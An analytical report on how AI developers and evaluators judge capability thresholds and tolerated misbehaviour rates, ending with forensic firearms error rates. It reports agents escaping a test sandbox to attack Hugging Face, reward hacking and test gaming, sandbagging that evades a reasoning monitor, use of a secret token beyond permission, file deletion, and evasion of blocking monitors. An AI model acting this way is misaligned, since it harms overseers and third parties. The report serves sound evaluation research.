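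The staff explained their doubts by saying that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new and lost track of large codebases. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic had deliberately included people in the survey who weren't heavy users, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. Its internal usage data was consistent with the survey, showing that the model had failed at many real research tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

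Anthropic hadn't decided in advance what survey result would count as crossing the threshold, although it expected a model above it to receive many positive answers from most parts of the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Anthropic admitted that the case for this conclusion was "more tenuous than for any previous model". It placed the model in a "gray zone" where "the margin to the threshold is unclear".

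Anthropic also took a precaution when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, by promising to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every more capable model, so that compliance with its policy wouldn't depend on such subjective assessments. For a model over the threshold, the policy required only such a report and a security standard that Anthropic already met. Formally finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would therefore have changed little in practice. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the sabotage report in March.

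### Why METR found the evidence inadequate

Anthropic also published its first Risk Report in February. It concluded that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR assessed this argument in March and April. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

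One serious objection was that the answer options were too coarse for cases where a miss would do serious harm. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. In the earlier example, where a miss was 90 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit was a probability of about 1.1%, and 16 answers of "under 50%" can't show that the true probability is below that. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people give any percentage.

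METR also doubted that the staff could judge this well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of survey answers about such effects. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model predicted what that model could do with better supporting software.

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically without doing so. For example, models might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while humans chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, assuming that models would automate it first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing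 AI's performance in different fields.

The reviewers then found a mistake in Anthropic's account of the result. The Risk Report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that Anthropic should have reported fifteen answers of "under 50%", some given only after follow-up, and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. The missing answer was 6% of the sample, and the error favoured the company's conclusion.

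METR considered its remaining criticisms of the survey minor:

- Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and they may have felt more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though it had no reason to think that the pressure was strong.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that their answers would help rule the next safety level in or out. A heading in it also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".
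- The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but the Risk Report left out the word, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.
- The sample was small. Even if 16 randomly chosen people had all said no, as many as one in six of the whole technical staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Even with a larger sample, nobody would know how the staff would have answered about a model that had crossed the threshold. People who work with a model every day see its failures up close. If most of them would have said "unlikely" in either case, their answers are weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

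METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from elsewhere. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. This is good evidence that Anthropic decided correctly, but much of it exists only because Anthropic released the model, so a company can't rely on evidence like this when deciding whether to release one.

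Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from METR's review and, because the arrangement was a pilot, to veto its publication entirely. It used neither power, and METR hopes to remove the general veto in future. The review's pointed criticism is some reassurance about METR's independence, but readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic had blocked.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

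On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

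On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work.

The evidence came from benchmarks, OpenAI's own experts and an outside company. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about some of the flaws during training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw the testers had given it, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while doing so it found and used two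 flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts also set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened against intrusion. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

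Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

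Whether this evidence meets OpenAI's threshold depends on how one reads the word "many". The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's own experts had demonstrated full attacks on two. A strict reader could have concluded that Astra was still at the High level, but OpenAI made the cautious choice and placed it higher.

OpenAI didn't publish numeric cutoffs for the cybersecurity tests, although the same system card gives them for biology. In one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the cutoff is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 41%. Real attacks on a handful of targets are harder to score as a percentage than a set of questions, which may explain the difference. But before it saw Astra's results, OpenAI could have stated what it expected a Critical model to achieve, even if only as a list of targets and a time limit.

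Numeric cutoffs don't remove the need for judgement either. On multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the cutoff of 80%. It refused to answer many of them, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%. OpenAI published both figures and said the test might be saturated. For its newest biology tests, which concern the Critical level, it surveyed 14 outside experts and still described most of the cutoffs as difficult to set.

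### Where the burden of proof falls

Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions while the evidence was unclear, but they classified their models differently. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, staff had to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold before clearing it. Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6 even though it admitted that it didn't know how far below the threshold the model was. OpenAI acted as soon as it could no longer rule out the danger, and later put Astra in the higher category on evidence that a sceptic could have disputed.

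A dangerous model and a merely impressive one would both pass a saturated test, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result barely changes the estimated chance of danger. To clear Opus 4.6 under the 1.1% limit on such tests alone, Anthropic would have had to put that chance below 1.1% before testing. That seems hard to justify, since Anthropic considered it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold. The survey and the usage data would have had to bring the estimate below the limit.

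In Anthropic's defence, the sabotage report reduced the harm that a wrong classification could do. But this precaution took little effort, since it consisted mainly of writing a document, whereas OpenAI's precautions delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It is easier to err on the side of safety when doing so requires little, so a default that has only ever required paperwork is weak evidence of what a developer would do if caution meant a delay.

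The formal classification still matters, because governments and other companies can respond to an announcement that a model has crossed a threshold. They have less to respond to when a developer says its model is below the threshold but some extra precautions have been taken. A company may also have mixed motives for declaring a threshold met, since doing so commits it to stronger safeguards but also advertises that its model is unusually powerful.

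Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, the model's safeguards had to sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI again judged whether they did. On one set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other protections for the requests that get through, but it didn't state in its announcement what refusal rate it would have considered too low.

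### The "zone of ambiguity" and version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic (2026) replaced its safety policy with a third version on 24 February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6. It explained that capability levels set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they had passed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity".

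Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

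The tests of Opus 4.6 had already shown how hard it was to set a cutoff in biology. In one trial, experts with PhDs used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of turning a written protocol into physical work. Groups using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, above both cutoffs, so the change did not affect the result. But a later model whose users averaged three failures would set off the old warning and not the new one.

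Anthropic said that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had applied the stronger safeguards. That protected against risks from its own models but did little to persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger and lead other companies and governments to act, but a company that isn't sure its own model has crossed a threshold can't make a convincing case to them.

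Anthropic's previous policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), treated a threshold as a condition. It publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals did. Most of the more demanding measures, such as security that could withstand the best-resourced attackers, became recommendations for the industry.

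Anthropic's new policy replaces fixed lists of safeguards with arguments. When a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a "strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must say whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. In the amended policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

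The thresholds still have some practical consequences. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the Risk Report omits too much for readers to judge the conclusion. If it has such a model, it must also delay development where necessary when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures that it can't yet match. In other circumstances, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

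Anthropic also justified the change by saying that governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed these arguments in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, while a report that calls the risk too high and then justifies a release would attract much less attention. They point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

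Williams and Freund still had a fairly positive view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and the old policy already contained an exception for cases where rivals didn't take similar precautions. They also took seriously Anthropic's argument that the old thresholds gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, because crossing could have required very expensive safeguards or a halt. On balance, they preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it wouldn't keep.

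The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving, objecting in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund are right that an honest policy is better than a false one, but that doesn't help someone who joined or supported the company because of the earlier version. The change also makes the new commitments harder to trust, since Anthropic could revise them in the same way.

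Anthropic has strengthened outside scrutiny since February. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the trust had not used this power when the August 2026 report appeared, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

### What replaced the survey

Version 3 also removed the threshold that the survey had addressed, so a model's ability to replace a junior researcher no longer matters in itself. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped the associated commitment to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The Risk Reports may cover some of the same material.

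The single threshold that remains for automated research is closer to the higher of the two old ones. Under the July 2026 wording, it is reached if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation and in a way that suggests further acceleration. Anthropic compares that speed with both the rate it would otherwise have expected and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.

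For later models, the main evidence is therefore the pace of progress rather than staff opinions about whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic had begun to collect some of this evidence for Opus 4.6, including data on how its employees used the model and how productive they were. Progress is easier to observe, but the evidence arrives late, because by the time several models have improved twice as fast as expected, the acceleration has already begun. The policy tries to deal with this by also counting a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet seen. METR had recommended earlier indicators, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on AI research.

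Anthropic has struggled to define the new threshold too. It revised the wording in April and again in July, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress remained steady.

That decision became relevant in November 2026, when METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The July wording requires progress to be twice as fast as it was in the past, so a finding that it is twice as fast as it would be today without AI isn't enough by itself.

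### How well tests measure the strongest models

The best-known measure of how much work AI models can do unaided is METR's "time horizon". METR times human experts on a large set of software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Opus 4.6 the estimate was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR warned against taking the number literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, or from less than a day's work to more than a working week. Anthropic's staff had doubted that Opus 4.6 could manage a week-long task by itself, and this test could neither confirm nor refute their view.

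The interval is so wide because the test is nearly saturated. Only five of its 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the estimate for a strong model depends on a few results. For many of the longest tasks, METR had to guess how long a human would need.

Test results are even harder to interpret when the model cheats. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. A developer with a 40-hour cutoff could have put the model on either side of it by changing the scoring rule.

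*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside check of METR's method, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The figures for individual models were less reliable. A systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. This matters to anyone deciding whether to release a particular model, because they need its individual figure rather than the trend that forecasters mostly need.

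Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that set its safety margin as a multiple of the time horizon would get a different amount of protection depending on the starting point.

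In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported for METR that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Their update adds harder tasks, including much longer ones and some that require judgement, Newsroom America reports. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

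These tasks come closer to what Anthropic's staff meant when they said Opus 4.6 lacked taste, and they leave much more room for improvement than the saturated tests. But a computer can't mark them, so they share some of the survey's weaknesses. A few experts at one organisation have to decide what counts as useful, and their standards may differ from another group's.

Testers also have to consider whether a model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could do this on evaluations without alerting a monitor that read its reasoning. OpenAI saw this only in tests where it had pushed the model to evade detection, and Astra generally respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor. Still, a low score from such a model is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a model that couldn't hide its abilities.

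## How often may a model misbehave before it fails?

A single success can settle a capability test, since a model that breaks into a hardened browser once has shown that it can. Propensity tests need a different kind of cutoff, because almost any model will do something forbidden if testers run it often enough. A model that cheats once in 10,000 runs is also far safer than one that cheats in every second run. The developer therefore has to choose a tolerated rate, the highest frequency of a particular misbehaviour it will accept.

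Even a rule that fails a model for a single misbehaviour involves choosing a limit, because its strictness depends on the number of test runs. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, on average, has a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 runs and almost no chance of passing one of 10,000. A developer can therefore relax the limit by testing less.

### Working out a tolerated rate

A tolerated rate depends on how often the situation arises, how bad each case is, and how many cases someone catches in time. Severity determines how many uncaught cases the developer can accept. The rest is division:

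tolerated rate = acceptable uncaught cases / (sessions that offer the opportunity × share of cases that go uncaught)

The figures below are invented, and count sessions and cases per million sessions.

| Behaviour | Sessions offering the opportunity | Share uncaught | Acceptable uncaught cases | Tolerated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating success in a report | 500,000 | 100% | 5,000 | 1% |
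| Deleting another team's files | 10,000 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| Attacking another company's systems | 100 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.01% |

The developer in this example accepts five million times fewer attacks than overstated reports, but the rate it tolerates is only 100 times lower, because opportunities for an attack are rare and monitoring stops most attacks.

Both of those assumptions could be wrong. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage tasks and hide them, the model had some success at avoiding the alert that pages the security team. Agents can also copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that in experiments on networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat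 in a team.

### What zero failures can show

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each test run and the runs are independent, the chance that it gets through 300 runs without misbehaving is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so after 300 clean runs testers can rule out rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 cases in a million sessions that each offered the same opportunity. The true number may be much smaller, but testers can't establish that from 300 runs.

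In general, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of clean runs. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs without a failure. With one failure, it takes about 4.7 million runs, and with two, about 6.3 million.

Testers can reduce these numbers by giving the model an opportunity to misbehave in every run. If only one session in 1,000 offers the opportunity, a limit of one case per million sessions allows the model to misbehave one time in 1,000 when it gets the chance, and about 3,000 clean runs are enough to test that. Testing the three behaviours in the table would take about 300, 3,000 and 30,000 clean runs. But this only works if the developer knows how often the opportunity arises in real use, and if the model behaves the same way when testers stage it.

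An automatic grader that wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless runs would produce about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million runs, and people would have to check them all before they could report that the model had not misbehaved in any run.

### OpenAI's test of out-of-scope attacks

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay separate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

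OpenAI then built a honeypot test around the same temptation. In ExploitGym, a model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden "flag" from its target. OpenAI took the hardest problems and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol targeted this infrastructure in 56% of runs and that Astra, which OpenAI had just classified as Critical for cybersecurity, never did. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking.

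OpenAI's written account gives percentages rather than counts, but they imply a minimum number of runs. In an updated version of the test, Sol solved its assigned problem legitimately 0.3% of the time. That requires at least 286 runs, because even one success in fewer runs would round to a higher figure. If Astra also had 286 runs, its result of zero would put an upper limit of about 1% on its rate in this situation. The limit would be higher if many runs used the same problem, since those runs would tend to turn out alike. In the extreme case of 30 problems whose outcomes never varied between runs, it would be nearly 10%.

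The comparison with Sol is much more reliable. A model that attacked as often as Sol would have only about a 0.03% chance of leaving the honeypot alone in all ten independent runs, so there is little doubt that Astra behaves better than Sol in this test.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test covers only two planted services and doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, including trying to slip harmful code into open-source software. When the testers forbade internet access more explicitly in the rules, this fell to 2 of 500 runs.

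### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One benchmark covers reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut to satisfy the scoring system instead of doing the job properly. Gray Swan puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheats. Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

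| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The tracker's overview labels the scale "lower is better" but doesn't name a passing rate. A passing rate would clearly separate the top of this table from the bottom but would be harder to apply in the middle. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer who wanted agents that cheat less than 5% of the time couldn't be sure that it qualifies.

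Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### Do test rates predict rates in use?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra before its release, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given this awareness and a testing period of only three days.

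If a model recognises half of 300 runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 150 provide information, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour after a clean result doubles from 1% to 2%. If it recognises tests without mentioning it, nobody knows how many runs to discard.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, because the model may take risks it believes are harmless. AISI couldn't tell how much this explained Astra's attacks, since the model often considered that its environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. But AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking forbidden actions. A developer therefore can't dismiss a failure just because the model said the target was fake.

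One reply is to test models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how OpenAI does this. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these responses. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic to check their forecasts.

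Williams and colleagues looked at types of forbidden content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 across several releases in the GPT-5 series. The forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests made of deliberately difficult prompts. Models also mistook the simulations for tests about as rarely as they did real traffic. The forecasts were less accurate about the rates themselves. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but for GPT-5.4 they weren't reliably better overall than assuming that nothing would change. In the worst case for that model, the researchers forecast 1.7 cases of one type of reward hacking per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have released the model believing it was well below the limit. Errors of that size call for a safety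 margin of at least twentyfold, unless the developer can make the simulation more realistic. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

OpenAI also simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks for Astra. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases, against 73 for Sol. Astra's rate is about 630 cases per million tasks, with a range of roughly 430 to 880 from sampling error alone. In one case, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without clear permission. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

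Outside evaluators would find it hard to repeat this work because, as OpenAI points out, real conversations are private and developers usually can't share them. Williams and colleagues got weaker but still useful forecasts from public collections of chats. Researchers can also measure misbehaviour directly after release. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that about 2% involved severe evasion of monitoring and about 2% involved severe misrepresentation of success. Each rate is about thirty times Astra's, but the agents, tasks and definitions of a severe case differ.

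A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, rejects any attempt to draw general conclusions about alignment from counts of misbehaviour on everyday tasks. This is a fair criticism of the claim that a model is "aligned", since ordinary coding work rarely offers a chance to do something catastrophic. The criticism applies less to a narrower limit, such as one on how often an agent deletes files without permission during everyday work, because evaluators can learn a lot about that from everyday tasks.

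### Who chose the scenarios?

An average over scenarios also depends on which scenarios the testers included. A model that cheated 20% of the time in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated 0.8% of the time in every scenario. The first model would be a serious problem for a company whose work resembled that one scenario.

Different testers get very different cheating rates for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs on AISI's hacking tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. It cheated at more than four times that rate on OpenAI's honeypot test, which used only the hardest problems. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviews the runs may miss some cheating.

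How often a model cheats also depends on its instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% by adding explicit rules and warning that cheating meant automatic failure, though four of the models cheated more under stricter instructions. A developer could meet a 10% limit by changing the prompt, but this would be legitimate only if its customers' agents received the same instructions.

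These differences make a single average a poor basis for a limit, but they matter less when testers publish the results for each scenario. Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A buyer whose agents manage shared storage can give that result more weight. A developer could set a separate limit for each scenario, so that good behaviour in one couldn't offset bad behaviour in another.

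### Should developers publish a limit?

At least one developer has published a limit. xAI (2025) said that its August 2025 risk management framework would outline "quantitative thresholds". The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the threshold for misalignment, a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on the MASK benchmark. MASK measures how often models knowingly make false statements, so a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. The post also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

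xAI continued to measure deception with a modified version of MASK, as xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes. But in its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) gives no tolerated rate where it explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It refers instead to "appropriate safety margins" and an overall judgement of the evidence.

OpenAI appears to apply limits of its own. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before any internal use of Astra, and its announcement of 1 September refers to strengthened alignment "thresholds". Neither document specifies what result would block a model.

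One practical reason to hesitate before publishing a numerical limit is that developers keep revising their tests, which can make the limit meaningless. For example, OpenAI tests whether a model tries to get around a second model that has blocked one of its commands. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs on the original version of the test and 7.3% on an updated one. With a limit of 6%, it would have passed the first and failed the second. A developer might also choose an easier test to stay within a published limit.

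Still, publication was useful in the xAI case, because critics could see that both the number and the test were inadequate only after xAI had published them. Without a limit, a developer can always point to an improvement on its previous model, but that improvement may not be enough. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags per task than Sol, but the total number of serious flags would still rise if people gave Astra more than about 2.1 times as many tasks.

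## How should inconclusive results count in an error rate?

Some tests end without an answer, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's at first did for Astra. Forensic scientists call such results "inconclusive" and have argued for years about how to count them in experts' error rates. The argument is especially heated among people who match bullets to guns. The same set of answers can give an error rate of about 1% or about 66%, depending on how the inconclusive results are counted.

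### What firearms examiners compare

When a gun fires, the barrel scratches the bullet, and the firing pin and other parts mark the cartridge case. An examiner uses a comparison microscope to view a bullet or case from a crime scene next to one test-fired from a suspect's gun, then judges whether the same gun fired both.

Some marks on a bullet show only the type of gun that fired it. Every gun of one model has the same number of grooves in its barrel, for example. To link a bullet to a particular gun, the examiner relies on finer marks that come from wear and small accidents of manufacture. Guns made one after another with the same tool can share some of these finer marks, which makes the guns easy to confuse.

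US examiners usually choose their answer from a scale published by the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE):

- **Identification:** the marks agree more closely than marks from two different guns could.
- **Elimination:** the marks disagree significantly, so the bullets came from different guns.
- **Inconclusive:** the marks don't justify either answer. Grade A leans towards identification, B is neutral and C leans towards elimination.
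- **Unsuitable:** the marks are too poor to compare.

An examiner therefore has two decision thresholds, one for identification and one for elimination, and results between them are inconclusive. Moving the thresholds further apart reduces both false identifications and false eliminations, but leaves more cases undecided.

An inconclusive result can matter a great deal to a defendant. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes a case in Washington, D.C., in which the city's crime laboratory linked cartridge cases to a single gun. Prosecutors asked for a check by independent examiners, who concluded that the cases came from two guns. The laboratory's examiners looked again and agreed, but after meeting with their managers they reported the result as "inconclusive".

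### The 2016 council report

Examiners can't fully explain how they reach their judgements, so researchers measure their accuracy from their answers alone. In a "black-box" study, they give examiners pairs of bullets or cartridge cases whose origin the researchers know, and count how often the answers are right.

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the studies of firearms examination and rejected most of them because of their design. In four of the studies, the gun that had fired each bullet or cartridge case was always among the options, so an examiner could get a perfect score by picking the closest match. Examiners in these studies answered "inconclusive" only 0.2% of the time, and 0.02% of their firm answers were false identifications.

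PCAST found only one study with an appropriate design, run by the Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, with 218 examiners. In this study, the right gun might be absent. Out of 2,178 comparisons between different guns, the examiners made 1,421 eliminations and 22 false identifications, and called 735 inconclusive. PCAST left out the inconclusives and calculated an error rate of 22 in 1,443, or 1 in 66. Counting them as correct answers would have given a rate of 1 in 99.

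PCAST wanted at least two good studies from different groups but had only one. It concluded that firearms analysis fell short of the criteria for scientific validity, but left the courts to decide whether to admit the evidence. It also criticised AFTE's theory of identification as circular. The theory allows an identification when the marks are in "sufficient agreement", but defines sufficient agreement as the examiner being convinced that a different origin is extremely unlikely.

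The US Justice Department rejected PCAST's claim that only black-box studies of this kind can establish error rates, HSToday reported, but researchers had already begun planning a larger study.

### The FBI/Ames study

The Ames Laboratory ran the new study with the FBI. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reported results from 173 volunteer examiners. Examiners received packets of 15 bullet comparisons and 15 cartridge-case comparisons. Each comparison included one item of unknown origin and two known to come from a single gun. About a third of the comparisons were true matches. The researchers chose guns and ammunition that produce difficult comparisons, and asked examiners not to discuss their answers with colleagues.

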